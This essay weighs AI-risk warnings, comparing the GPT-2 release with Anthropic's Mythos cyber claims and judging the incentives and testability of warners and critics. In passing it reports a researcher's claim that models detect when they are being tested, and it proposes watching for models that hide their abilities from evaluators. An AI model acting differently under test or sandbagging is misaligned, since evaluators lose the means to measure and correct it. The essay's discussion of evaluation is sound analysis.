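Sceptics often compare such announcements to OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* introduced the model that February and reported that it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version first, then larger ones in stages. In August two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

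The harm that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 therefore didn't occur, at least in those nine months. But the company had never been certain that it would. In February it said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was right, and described the decision partly as an experiment in how to release AI responsibly. Newspapers that called the model too dangerous to release made OpenAI sound more certain than it was.

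The warning about GPT-2 was also harder to test, because it was mainly a prediction about what people would choose to do with a text generator, which no lab test could settle in advance. With Mythos, Anthropic made claims about specific flaws in particular programs, which others could look up, and a government institute could measure the model's skill at breaking into networks.

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so both cases belong to his record as well as his companies'. One alarm came to little and events have largely supported the other, but two cases are too few to estimate how often he is right. We also can't learn much about extinction from either case, because a person can be a good judge of how well a model hacks and a poor judge of what a superintelligent system would do.

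### What to check in a warning

Giving a warning against one's own interests is evidence of sincerity. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counts this in his favour, and it is hard to believe that he was trying to raise the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, so he has some financial interest in the industry. Hubinger kept his job, but when his employer was about to sell shares to the public, he admitted that it had no plan for superintelligence, which most employers would resent. These sacrifices and risks are much weaker evidence that the warnings are right, since people have made larger sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

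Independent testing is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anybody's character. Evaluators can't test for extinction, but they can test many of the claims that lead people to expect it. Coxon told Axios, for example, that models detect when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. An outside laboratory could confirm or refute that. But it would need access to the models, and the companies decide how much to give and which results to publish, as METR found with Anthropic.

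A warning should also include specific predictions. Forlini complains that Coxon named no project that the companies should shut down, gave no example of leaders ignoring a danger and proposed no law. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was concerned about what pressure would make it do later. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves outsiders little to check. Hubinger's estimate is hard to test for a different reason. If the chance of extinction this decade is 10 per cent, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so survival would hardly count against his estimate. He could make his view easier to test by saying what he expects to see within a year or two if he is right, such as models that hide their abilities from evaluators.

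Past accuracy is useful evidence if the critic looks at the right predictions. Jones lists Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for the metaverse and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. All three were optimistic, and none was made by Coxon or Hubinger. They are a good reason to distrust Altman when he says AI will fix the climate, but a poor reason to distrust a pessimist. Serazio makes a closer comparison with the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others asked for a pause in developing more powerful AI. The letter used much the same language, and civilisation has survived the three and a half years since. But a warning about "profound risks" that gives no date can't be proved wrong, which is a fault in the warning and also a reason not to count it as a false alarm.

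The people who dismiss a warning have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, and would lose a lot of money if governments slowed development. Suppose the head of a company like that would call AI safe 99 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 95 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. His reassurance should then lower a 5 per cent estimate of the danger only to about 4.8 per cent.

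Most of the critics of September 2026 have a far smaller stake. Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*, and Jones was writing for the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on the harms of AI. Critics can win readers by exposing hype, just as others can by predicting doom. That doesn't make their objections wrong, and critics sometimes say things we wouldn't expect from their apparent interests. Jones, who calls the warnings childish, also writes that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that the existential threat is "very real".
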